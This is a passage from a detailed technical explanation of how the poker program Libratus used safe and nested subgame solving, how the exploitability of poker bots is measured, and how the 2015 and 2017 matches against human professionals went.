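The simplest method, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, calculate how likely each hand is on that assumption, and solve the rest of the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show what can go wrong.

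The owner of a coin sees how it lands, but the other player, the guesser, does not. The owner can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails. Or the owner can play, and the guesser then names a side. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The guesser can also forfeit, which pays the owner $1 and is never a good choice.

The guesser's best strategy is to say heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. The owner then earns an average of $0.75 − $0.25 = $0.50 by playing a heads coin and loses an average of $0.50 by playing a tails coin, the same as selling in each case. The owner therefore averages zero. If the two selling prices were swapped, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time instead, even though the guessing part of the game would be the same.

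Suppose a poor blueprint has the owner play three-quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. The guesser says heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits otherwise. An owner who knows the guesser's strategy can sell every heads coin and play every tails coin, for an average profit of 50 cents.

Unsafe solving tries to improve the guesser's strategy. If the owner follows the blueprint, 60% of the coins in play are heads, so the best reply is to guess heads every time. But this recalculated strategy is more exploitable than the one it replaced, because the owner can sell every heads coin and play every tails coin, earning 50 cents on heads and $1 on tails, an average of 75 cents.

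### Giving the opponent a way out

Safe subgame solving does not rely on the opponent having followed the blueprint. It adds a choice at the start of the subgame, and the result is called an augmented subgame. For Libratus, the construction had four steps:

1. The opponent receives a random hand.
2. Libratus receives a hand, drawn with the probabilities that its own earlier strategy and the opponent's cards imply.
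3. The opponent looks at the hand and either enters the subgame or takes a fixed payoff that ends the augmented game. The payoff is an estimate, taken from the blueprint, of what this hand is worth to the opponent in the subgame.
4. If the opponent enters, the two sides play to the end of the hand, with no merged hands and a wide choice of bet sizes.

Libratus solved this game with CFR+, keeping track of all the opponent's possible hands at once instead of dealing one at random. It then used its own strategy from the solution to continue the real hand and discarded the opponent's strategy.

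The simulated opponent can take a fixed payoff with any hand instead of playing on, so the new strategy has to defend against every hand. If Libratus defended mainly against the most likely hands and left another hand with an easy profit, the opponent would play on with that hand and take the fixed payoff with the rest. Libratus can prevent this only by limiting what the opponent can win with each hand to about that hand's fixed payoff or less.

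In Coin Toss, an owner who plays against the blueprint's guesser earns 0 with a heads coin and 50 cents with a tails coin. With these as the fixed payoffs, the guesser must say heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time, so it can't say heads every time. But the blueprint also meets both conditions, so this method, known as resolving, might return the blueprint unchanged, including its pointless forfeits. Researchers originally used resolving to save memory, so that a program could store only the payoffs and reconstruct the strategy when needed.

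Another method, Maxmargin, lowers the opponent's results further. The margin for a hand is its fixed payoff minus what the opponent could earn with it by entering, and Maxmargin finds the strategy that maximizes the smallest margin. In Coin Toss, the guesser then says heads 62.5% of the time and never forfeits. Both margins are 25 cents, and the owner's best average result falls from 50 cents to 37.5 cents.

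CFR may not find this strategy in the ordinary augmented subgame. Programmers therefore modify the game so that the opponent chooses which hand to start with, and subtract that hand's fixed payoff from the winnings. The opponent picks the hand with the smallest margin, so the other side has to improve that margin. Both constructions remain in use. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) applies equilibrium refinements, stricter criteria for choosing among equilibria, to games of this kind.

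### Hands the opponent should have folded

Earlier safe methods defended against all hands equally, including those no sensible opponent would still hold. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a two and a seven of different suits, which players consider the worst starting hand and should fold immediately. If a subgame solver must prevent this hand from doing any better on the turn, it may have to defend less well against hands the opponent is likely to have.

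Suppose the small blind holds this hand and would lose $60 on average by continuing against the blueprint. Folding loses only the $50 already in the pot, so continuing is a $10 mistake. Libratus can therefore let the hand earn slightly more later, as long as folding remains at least as good. It does this by adding the $10 to the hand's fixed payoff. The simulated opponent is then less likely to enter with that hand, and Libratus can concentrate on the others.

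The same allowance helps in Coin Toss. Against the blueprint, an owner who plays a heads coin earns 0 instead of the 50 cents from selling it. Raising the fixed payoff for heads from 0 to 50 cents makes Maxmargin guess heads only half the time, and the owner's best average result falls to 25 cents.

One mistake before the flop can lead to a different subgame for every flop, and Libratus may recalculate its strategy after any of them. The average gain it allows the hand across all flops must therefore stay within the original $10. If it were going to recalculate for only one flop, it could allow the hand a large gain there, because that flop would rarely come.

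The opponent's mistake may also be smaller than it appears. If the better alternative was another bet, Libratus might have recalculated its response and made that bet less profitable too. The value of folding is certain because it ends the hand. For their theorem on this method and their experiments, Brown and Sandholm therefore counted only what the opponent could have saved by choosing an action that ended the game immediately.

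### How accurate the estimates have to be

Earlier safe methods set each fixed payoff to the most the opponent could earn against the blueprint in the full game. This guaranteed that the new strategy would be no more exploitable than the blueprint, but that standard is easy to meet when the blueprint is poor. In Coin Toss, the payoff for tails is 50 cents only because the blueprint's guesser plays badly. These methods had existed for about three years, but programs did not use them in competition, because they lost to unsafe solving in direct matches.

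Libratus instead used estimates of what each hand would be worth if Libratus played the subgame as well as possible. These came from the solution of the abstraction, which limits the actions each side can choose. Such estimates can be accurate even when the abstraction's strategies are poor. Brown and Sandholm tested this on a small version of hold'em that ends after the flop. With perfect play, the dealer wins about 37 mbb/game, and an abstraction only 0.02% of the game's size gave an estimate of 35. But against worst-case opponents, the abstraction's strategy for the dealer lost 21 mbb/game, and its strategy for the other seat lost 112.

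Theorem 1 in Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus bounds how much errors in the estimates can increase the program's exploitability. It compares the program with the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in a chosen set of non-overlapping subgames. Suppose each estimate is within *D* of the most the opponent's hand could earn against that strategy. If the program uses Maxmargin, with these estimates as payoffs, to solve the subgames it reaches, its exploitability is at most 2*D* higher than that strategy's.

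The proof uses the error *D* twice. Against the best strategy, no opponent's hand can earn more than *D* above its estimate, so every margin is at least −*D*. Maxmargin chooses the strategy with the largest minimum margin, so its margins are also at least −*D*, and each hand can earn at most its estimate plus *D*. The estimate may be up to *D* higher than what the hand would earn against the best strategy, so the total increase is at most 2*D*. Earlier in the game, the opponent chooses among actions whose values are averages of these results, so neither the averages nor the best choice among them can rise by more than 2*D*.

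With perfect estimates, Maxmargin solves Coin Toss exactly. The payoffs are 50 cents for heads and −50 cents for tails, and the guesser can meet both only by saying heads 25% of the time. If the estimates were 40 cents and −40 cents, *D* would be 10 cents, and the guesser would say heads 30% of the time. The owner could then average 5 cents, below the theorem's limit of 20 cents.

The table compares the methods on the same blueprint.

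| Guesser's method | Says heads | Owner's best average result |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | 50 cents |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 75 cents |
| Resolving | 50% to 75% | 25 to 50 cents |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 37.5 cents |
| Maxmargin with allowance for mistakes | 50% | 25 cents |
| Maxmargin with estimates 10 cents off | 30% | 5 cents |
| Maxmargin with exact values | 25% | 0 |

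Resolving and Maxmargin can still rely too heavily on the exact payoffs. Suppose the estimated payoffs for two opposing hands are 1 and 10, and the solver treats these as limits. A strategy that holds the hands to 0.99 and 9.99 satisfies both limits, while one that holds them to 1.01 and 0 exceeds the first by 0.01. The second strategy is almost certainly better, since no estimate is accurate to a hundredth, but a safe solver would reject it. Brown and Sandholm proposed drawing each payoff at random from a range around the estimate and showing the result only to the opponent. Small violations then matter little, and the solver can accept them in exchange for large gains elsewhere.

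### Responding to unexpected bets

Earlier programs rounded any bet outside their abstraction to a nearby size. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but the right response to $150 may differ considerably from the response to either $100 or $200. Including more bet sizes would reduce the error, but the abstraction would soon become too large to solve.

From the turn onwards, Libratus added the opponent's exact bet to the game and solved a new subgame that began after it. For each hand the opponent might hold, it set a fixed payoff equal to the value of the best action already in the abstraction. Suppose that, with a particular hand, the opponent could have checked for an average result of $30, bet $100 for $40, or bet $200 for $55. If the opponent bet $150, the fixed payoff for that hand would be $55. The best action might be different for another hand. Libratus looked for a response to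 the unusual bet that gave the opponent no more than the fixed payoff with any hand.

In practice, Libratus solved a new subgame after every opposing bet, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In tests on a small poker game, it reduced exploitability more than tenfold compared with rounding bet sizes, and Brown and colleagues later called it the key breakthrough behind Libratus. A University of Alberta team independently developed a similar method for its program DeepStack.

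Unsafe solving requires the probability that the opponent would make the bet with each hand, but the blueprint has no such probabilities for a bet it doesn't contain. The solver therefore has to start from the point before the bet and also recalculate its responses to all the other bets the opponent could have made there. If the unexpected bet is the first action of the hand, this means solving the whole game again.

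Because Libratus built its subgames during play, it could also vary its bet sizes. When it first solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all the sizes by a random percentage between 0 and 8, and it used the adjusted sizes until the hand ended. The professionals therefore faced slightly different bet sizes from hand to hand and had to keep adapting.

### Filling gaps overnight

Libratus still rounded most unexpected bets before the flop and on the flop to sizes in its blueprint. Solving a subgame that early would have required merging many hands, while the blueprint merged none on these rounds, so a new solution was unlikely to be better. The blueprint contained many bet sizes for these rounds, which kept the rounding errors small, but an opponent could look for bets that fell between those sizes.

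The self-improver used the professionals' bets to find these gaps. Each day during the match, it counted the bet sizes that all four players had used in the first betting round. It ranked these sizes by frequency and distance from the nearest size in the blueprint, then selected three to work on overnight. Brown and Sandholm set the number at three because the available computers could typically solve about that many to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. If a calculation had progressed far enough by morning, Libratus added the new size and its response to the blueprint. It then used that response whenever an opponent bet that amount or close to it.

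Programs that learn from their opponents usually look for mistakes to exploit, as Sandholm explains in Spice (2017), *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*. The self-improver instead used the professionals' bets only to decide which parts of the game to work on. It then computed its response by looking for an equilibrium, without assuming the professionals would make any particular mistake after the bet, so the improvements should work against any opponent.

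Brown and Sandholm say only that Libratus did not exploit opponents "to a first approximation". Its self-improver had two versions. In one, the simulated opponent could choose between the new bet size and a default size. In the other, the new size was the only bet available, so the solution assumed that an opponent who bet would always choose it. This assumption matters because a player who uses several sizes may reserve one for particular hands. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this version was riskier and could even be seen as exploitative. Libratus used its results only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time.

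### Where the theory stops

The proofs do not cover everything Libratus did during the match. In a note to their paper, Brown and Sandholm state that Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, when play first reached the turn, and safe solving after that. They chose unsafe solving for this step because it often performs well and requires less precomputed information, but Theorem 1 does not apply to it. The later safe calculations started from the unsafe solution, so they protected a strategy that had no guarantee.

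Brown and Sandholm later argued that unsafe solving is usually hard to exploit when the subgame starts just after a deal with many possible outcomes, as it does on the turn. But in their own tests on one version of the small flop game, the subgame started just after a deal with 1,755 distinct outcomes, and unsafe solving made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as it had been without subgame solving.

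The safe steps use estimates of what the opponent could earn, so, as Brown and Sandholm acknowledge, they can in theory produce a strategy that is more exploitable than the blueprint. Sandholm calls the method "totally safe", meaning that the result is no worse than the blueprint, but that holds for the earlier methods, which used upper limits on the opponent's earnings. How much more exploitable the strategy can become depends on *D*. Measuring *D* would require the values under the best possible subgame strategies, which the program is still trying to find. The theorem therefore explains why good estimates lead to good play, but it gives no figure for Libratus's exploitability.

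The proof also assumes that the solver maximises the smallest margin. Brown and Sandholm note that this is certain if the subgame contains no abstraction. Libratus merged no hands in its subgames but considered only some of the possible bets, so it did not meet that condition. The proof is for Maxmargin, but in Brown and Sandholm's tests resolving worked far better than Maxmargin when the payoffs were estimates.

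CFR's convergence proof requires players to remember their own cards and actions, but merging hands on the turn and river discards some information about the cards. The proof therefore does not show that the blueprint was close to an equilibrium, even within its own abstraction. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it requires perfect memory only in the real game and allows any strategy as the blueprint. However, it compares against the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. That strategy usually plays exactly as the blueprint does before the flop and on the flop, so any mistakes there affect both equally and are not included in the 2*D*. Libratus also rounded bets in these two rounds and adjusted the computed probabilities before using them, and the theorem covers neither step.

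## Exploitability tests and matches between programs

Theorem 1 gives no figure for Libratus's exploitability, so the evidence has to come from measurement. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in small games, but in full no-limit hold'em they have to rely on partial tests and on matches between programs.

### Computing the worst case

To find a strategy's exploitability, a computer holds the strategy fixed and computes the opponent's best reply. It starts from the end of the game and moves backward, choosing the most profitable action at each of the opponent's information sets. This is easier than solving the game because only one side's strategy changes, but the traditional method visits every situation that can arise. No-limit hold'em is far too large for that. Limit hold'em also seemed too large until 2011, when researchers at the University of Alberta found a much faster method.

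Four years later, the Alberta group used the faster calculation to check Cepheus, their program for two-player limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues had run CFR+ on 200 machines for 68.5 days, completing 1,579 passes through the whole game. They kept the last iteration's strategy because it was less exploitable than the average strategy. Its exploitability is 0.986 mbb/game.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because luck would hide so small a weakness. Suppose an opponent who knows Cepheus's strategy perfectly plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. One time in 20, luck would still shift the average result in Cepheus's favour by at least

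1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/game

where 5,000 mbb is the standard deviation of a single hand. Even this opponent would therefore have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

### Why match results hide weaknesses

Researchers also used Cepheus as a nearly perfect opponent for older limit hold'em programs. The table compares each program's exploitability with its average loss to Cepheus over two million hands. Hyperborean was Alberta's entry in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and Polaris was the Alberta program that played against professionals.

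| Program | Exploitability (mbb/game) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2011 and CFR-BR used the same abstraction, but CFR-BR's algorithm searched it for the strategy that would be least exploitable in the real game. CFR-BR was almost two-thirds less exploitable, but its results against Cepheus were not measurably different. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than the previous year's version but was much more exploitable. Its designers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail but had no theoretical guarantee.

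In the river example from the first section, a bettor who faces an equilibrium caller averages 75 chips a hand whether the bettor never bluffs, always bluffs or bluffs at the correct rate. No match against this caller, however long, would show that never bluffing and always bluffing are exploitable.

A competition can even reward an exploitable strategy. If every caller in the field folds 60% of the time, constant bluffing averages 80 chips against each of them, while balanced play averages 75. The constant bluffer would lose this lead only if a caller responded by no longer folding, which a program with a fixed strategy cannot do.

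### Subgame solving in small games

Brown and Sandholm tested the methods behind Libratus on versions of no-limit hold'em with two or three betting rounds and two bet sizes. They computed a blueprint for each game, merging hands only on the last round. They then measured the program's exploitability when it followed the blueprint to the end and when it recalculated the last round by unsafe or safe subgame solving. The table gives exploitability in mbb/game.

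| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

The figures for the small two-round game are probably ten times too high. In their companion paper on subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm give 9.128, 0.5514 and 2.258 for what appears to be the same test, and the figures in the other two columns match. The lower figures are more plausible because two coarser blueprints for the same game were exploitable for 37 and 89 mbb/game, and a finer one should be less exploitable. The comparison between methods is the same with either set of figures.

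Safe solving reduced exploitability more than fourfold in all three games. The companion paper tested it on three blueprints for each game, and it improved on the blueprint in all nine tests, although its estimated payoffs carried no guarantee. It also did better than unsafe solving in six of the nine.

The 397 stands out because unsafe solving had worked well in the same game with coarser blueprints. The next table shows results for the large two-round game with flop hands merged into different numbers of groups.

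| Groups on the flop | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 284 | 65.6 | 49.3 |
| 2,000 | 165 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 30,000 | 41.4 | 397 | 9.84 |

Unsafe solving removed about three-quarters of the blueprint's exploitability with 200 or 2,000 groups, but with 30,000 groups and a much better blueprint, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. Coin Toss shows how such a failure can happen. Brown and Sandholm do not trace this one to a specific cause, but take it as an example of how much the method's results vary.

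This matters for Libratus, which used unsafe solving once in each hand, when play reached the turn. The closest test is the three-round game, where solving also began just after the turn card and unsafe solving did almost as well as safe solving. But that game ended on the turn, and its blueprint had only 20,000 groups there, compared with Libratus's 2.5 million. The large two-round game suggests that a finer blueprint does not prevent unsafe solving from failing. The failure in that game showed up only in an exploitability calculation, which nobody can do exactly for the full game.

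A separate experiment tested bets missing from the blueprint. The game allowed three bet sizes, but the blueprint included only two, and the opponent could use the third. Rounding the missing bet to a nearby size left the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/game, or almost one and a half big blinds per hand. Nested subgame solving reduced this to 148 mbb/game in its unsafe form and 119 in its safe form. Replacing rounding with subgame solving therefore mattered much more than the choice between safe and unsafe solving.

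### Matches against Baby Tartanian8

For the full game, Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against their own earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, beating the next two programs by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/game. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
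| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested subgame solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested subgame solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was about as strong as the older program, and its small loss could easily be luck. Adding subgame solving improved the result by 71 mbb/game. If the two tests were independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 32 mbb/game, so the improvement is clear, but it could be anywhere from roughly 39 to 103 mbb/game.

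Baby Tartanian8 rounded unfamiliar bets, so Libratus might have won by choosing sizes the older program handled badly. To check this, Brown and Sandholm limited Libratus to bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, and Libratus still won by 59 mbb/game. Baby Tartanian8 could still make bets missing from Libratus's abstraction, so if anything the test favoured the older program.

One version of the program deleted the small probabilities that CFR leaves on poor actions. Doing so improves results against an opponent that doesn't adapt, but Brown and Sandholm note that it also makes the strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. The full program did not do this on the turn or river.

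These matches were also a narrow test, because Baby Tartanian8 came from the same two researchers, used a similar method for merging hands, and could not adapt during play. In the 2026 interview *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Brown recalled that luck affected the matches so much that the team didn't have a good sense of Libratus's win rate before it played professionals. He had also worried that people would adapt and find weaknesses that no program had found.

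After the professional match, Sandholm and Brown saw little reason to arrange more contests between programs. In *Science AMA Series* (2017), a public question-and-answer session, they said that further matches would be expensive and that Libratus had already beaten the best established program and top specialists. They also said that the Alberta team behind DeepStack had declined a match against Baby Tartanian8.

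### How much calculation during play was worth

The value of calculation during play, which researchers call "search", depends on what the same effort could have achieved in advance, for example by computing a finer blueprint. Results in the Brown and Sandholm companion paper allow a rough comparison in the small games. "Coarse" means 200 groups of hands on the last round, "fine" means 30,000 in the two-round games and 20,000 in the three-round game, and "search" here means the safe method from the earlier tables. All figures are exploitability in mbb/game.

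| Game | Coarse blueprint | Fine blueprint | Coarse blueprint with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round | 88.7 | 9.13 | 10.2 |
| Large two-round | 284 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| Three-round | 685 | 346 | 117 |

In the two-round games, search reduced exploitability almost as much as using 150 times as many groups in the last round. In the three-round game, search helped far more than a hundredfold increase in groups, which only halved exploitability. Combining search with the fine blueprint gave the best results in all three games, so the two kinds of computation complement each other.

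Brown has since argued that other areas of AI undervalue search. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Brown (2026) argues that the annual poker competition had become a contest between ever-larger models, then uses a chart from the companion paper to show the importance of planning. In a podcast with Imbue, an AI research company, Brown said that the methods for poker and Go had been fairly specific to those games, but that a general way to use extra computation when answering could bring language models "huge, huge gains".

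The poker evidence supports part of this argument. The chart in the slides comes from "a medium-sized poker game", where researchers could compute exploitability exactly. In full no-limit hold'em, search added about 70 mbb/game in matches against one opponent, Baby Tartanian8. Brown and Sandholm did not test a series of larger blueprints in those matches, so the results do not show how much larger a blueprint would need to be to gain as much.

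### Local best response

In December 2016, a month before Libratus played the professionals, Lisý and Bowling published a way to look for a program's weaknesses in the full game (*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*). Their method, local best response (LBR), plays ordinary hands against the program while having access to its strategy.

LBR begins by treating all hands the opposing program might hold as equally likely, excluding those that contain LBR's own cards. After each of the program's actions, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand. It then chooses its own action by assuming that the program may fold immediately, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end.

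Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, nobody has bet, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning if the hand is played out. Checking is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 chips. If a bet of 100 would make the opponent fold 60% of the time, and LBR would win 20% of the time after a call, the bet is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44

so LBR bets. Since LBR follows the rules of poker, it cannot win more on average than the worst-case opponent would. Its winnings, apart from sampling error, are therefore a lower bound on the program's losses to that opponent.

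Lisý and Bowling tested two Hyperborean programs built for no-limit hold'em, along with Slumbot and Act1, which had finished second and third in the 2016 competition. The table shows LBR's winnings when it could only fold or call, and its best result when it could also bet.

| Program | LBR folds or calls only (mbb/game) | LBR's best result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 ± 68 | 5,062 ± 152 |
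| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 3,302 ± 122 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, the average of the two blinds. Each of these programs would lose more than four times that to its worst-case opponent. Yet in the 2016 competition, the margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 24 mbb/game. Slumbot beat Act1, although LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot.

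Baby Tartanian8 was not tested, because its developers could not support the evaluation before the deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable, since its developers had removed much of the randomness from its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit. Libratus's win over it by 63 mbb/game is therefore weak evidence that Libratus was close to an equilibrium.

Most of the losses came from merging hands. Against Hyperborean 2014, LBR achieved its best result using only bets in the program's abstraction, so the loss did not come from rounding bets. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that merged no hands but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. LBR won 2,403 mbb/game from it by using other bet sizes. Abstractions of that period could reduce the error from merging hands or the error from omitting bet sizes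 only by increasing the other, and Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close to an equilibrium would require a substantially different approach.

A large win for LBR proves that a program is exploitable, but a loss does not prove that the program is close to an equilibrium, because LBR can miss weaknesses. When LBR had to use the same four actions as the program that merged no hands, it lost 536 mbb/game, although an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent limited to those actions would have won 90. Its results also depend on when it may bet. Against Hyperborean 2013, LBR won 619 mbb/game when it chose among 56 bet sizes from the start of the hand, but 5,062 when it had to check or call until the turn, because it otherwise tended to make large bets too early.

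### What is known about Libratus in the full game

The LBR results do not necessarily apply to Libratus. LBR won most from the older programs by betting on the turn and river, where those programs merged hands and rounded bets. Libratus did neither on those rounds, though it still rounded most unexpected bets earlier in the hand.

The main text of the Brown and Sandholm paper gives exploitability figures for the small games but none for Libratus in full no-limit hold'em. In their question-and-answer session, Sandholm and Brown said only that the program approximated an equilibrium.

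Running LBR on Libratus would take a great deal of computing. Lisý and Bowling estimate that, for a program that spends most of its time solving endgames, a test with *n* bet sizes needs about *n* + 1 times the computation of ordinary play. With 56 sizes, each hand would take about 57 times the usual computation, and Libratus already used 50 supercomputer nodes per game. Outside researchers also lacked the program, because Brown and Sandholm withheld the code. They did so because people play no-limit hold'em for money, and published pseudocode for the main components instead.

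## The 2017 match against four professionals

Success against other programs had not carried over to matches against people. In 2014, a Carnegie Mellon program called Tartanian7 beat every opponent in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The next year, an improved version, Claudico, lost to four professionals. Programs in the competition mostly play fixed strategies, whereas human specialists look for weaknesses and change their play to exploit them. Libratus faced such specialists in a rematch in January 2017, and the earlier loss strongly influenced the match's design.

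### Claudico and the disputed tie

Between 24 April and 8 May 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 91.6 mbb/game with a big blind of 100 chips. Ganzfried (2015), who built Claudico with Brown and Sandholm, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*.

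*Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the university's announcement, gave each player's result over 20,000 hands. The last column converts each result to a rate.

| Professional | Chips won from Claudico | mbb/game |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | 529,033 | 265 |
| Doug Polk | 213,671 | 107 |
| Dong Kim | 70,491 | 35 |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | −40 |

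The same announcement called the match a "statistical tie", and Sandholm described even that as a tremendous achievement. Polk disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) that the researchers would not have called it a tie if the program had won by the same margin.

Ganzfried reports that the professionals' lead was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. On the usual two-sided test, this means that two equally good sides would finish at least this far apart between 5% and 10% of the time. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) places the result "on the very edge" of the test. Ganzfried's two levels imply a standard error of about 50 mbb/game, so the data fit anything from no real difference to a human advantage of nearly 200 mbb/game. "Tie" is a poor description of this result because the evidence favoured the professionals, though not strongly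 enough to rule out luck by the usual standard.

Spice and Watts also compare the lead with the $170 million that the two sides bet in total. This makes the lead look tiny, but its statistical significance depends on how much results vary from hand to hand, not on the total bet.

### How the professionals attacked Claudico

The team found two weaknesses in Claudico, which did not adjust to its opponents. Les told Pempus (2015), in *Jason Les*, that the team could therefore exploit any weakness "massively" without worrying that the program would detect this.

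One was rounding. When an opponent bet an amount outside Claudico's abstraction, the program picked one of the two nearest sizes at random. If the bet was *x* times the pot and the nearest sizes were *A* and *B*, it chose *A* with probability

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

For a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, *x* is 0.2. With *A* = 0 (a check) and *B* = 0.25, Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six. Such errors could build up over a hand. Claudico once folded an ace and a four of the same suit before the flop after putting in about half of its 20,000 chips. It needed about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against its opponent's pair of nines. But rounding had led the program to a strategy for a much smaller pot, in which it would have put in only about 7,000 chips. Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness.

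The other weakness was in how Claudico handled blockers, which are cards a player holds that the opponent therefore cannot have. If three spades are on the table and a player holds the ace of spades, for example, the opponent cannot have the best flush. On the river, Claudico grouped hands in a way that largely ignored this, so it sometimes made enormous bluffs with unsuitable cards. In one hand it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 without holding a spade. Les said he could call some of these bets because he held a card Claudico needed for the hand it was representing.

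Ganzfried and his colleagues removed Claudico's largest bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' analysis, Claudico had been making money with those bets. A flaw that experts can describe precisely may therefore cost a program less than they think, and may even be part of a profitable strategy.

Libratus dealt with both problems on the turn and river by using subgame solving. It still relied on rounding in the first two betting rounds, and the professionals concentrated on those rounds in 2017.

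### The design of the rematch

Kim and Les returned for the rematch, which ran from 11 to 30 January 2017, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou joined them. Spice explains in *Upping the Ante*, the university's announcement, that Sandholm and the professionals agreed to play 50% more hands because 80,000 had been too few to settle the first match. Playing 50% more hands divides the standard error by √1.5, or about 1.22. At 120,000 hands, a lead of 91.6 mbb/game would have passed the 95% test.

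Each professional played 30,000 hands, or about 1,500 a day, on two tables at once. The scheduled day ran from 11 a.m. until about 7 p.m.

No official ranking exists for two-player hold'em. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sandholm recruited players for the 2015 match on the recommendation of top professionals. For 2017, Brown said that the experiment needed some of the world's best specialists, and Phil Galfond, a well-known professional, said that each of the four would beat him "decisively". But Polk and Li, the two biggest winners against Claudico, did not take part, and Les considered Polk the best player in the world at this game. Kim and Les, who played in both matches, had together lost 9,991 chips to Claudico. These results do not show that the 2017 team was weaker, because luck could move one player's result over 20,000 hands by about 200 mbb/game either way.

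To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used mirrored deals. They paired the professionals and gave one member of each pair the cards that Libratus held against the other. Ganzfried illustrates the benefit with a pair of aces against a pair of kings. If one professional wins $5,000 with the aces, and the program wins $10,000 with the same aces against the other professional, the program has played the deal better. Mirroring cancels much of the luck in who gets the better hand, but some luck remains because the betting may differ between the two tables and one large pot can outweigh many small ones.

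Mirroring also created a security problem, because each professional's cards revealed what Libratus was holding at the partner's table. One member of each pair therefore played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room.

The prize pool was $200,000. According to Brown and Sandholm, each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Kim did best of the four and earned about $75,000. The 2015 match used a similar scheme with half the money.

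The prize pool gave each professional a reason to play well, but it was the same size whether the team won or lost. It also rewarded them for outdoing one another, which makes their cooperation more notable. The player in last place received $20,000 no matter how far behind he fell, so late in the match he had little financial reason to avoid reckless play.

Sandholm and Brown agreed with the professionals on one rule that favoured the humans. Libratus would not use information about how long its opponents took to act, but they could draw conclusions from its timing.

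### The result

Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead and beat all four professionals individually. The conversion to the standard measure is

1,766,250 chips ÷ 100 chips per big blind = 17,662.5 big blinds

17,662.5 big blinds ÷ 120,000 hands = 0.147 big blinds per hand

Libratus won at a rate of 147 mbb/game, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Communications of the ACM gives the rate correctly, but the university's December 2017 release, by Spice, mistakenly gives it as 14.7 big blinds per game, which would mean a win of about 176 million chips.

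Polk called the match "an absolute beatdown". The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes him as saying that the professionals lost at about 2.5 times the rate Claudico had. That is roughly the ratio of the total chips lost in the two matches. Because the second match was longer, the margin per hand was 1.6 times as large.

Specialists have beaten each other by similar margins. Kim won a challenge match against Nick Frame at 139 mbb/game, and Polk beat Ben Sulsky at 247 mbb/game. Each match lasted only 15,000 hands, so luck may account for much of either figure. The Libratus result stands out because its large margin came from a match with eight times as many hands.

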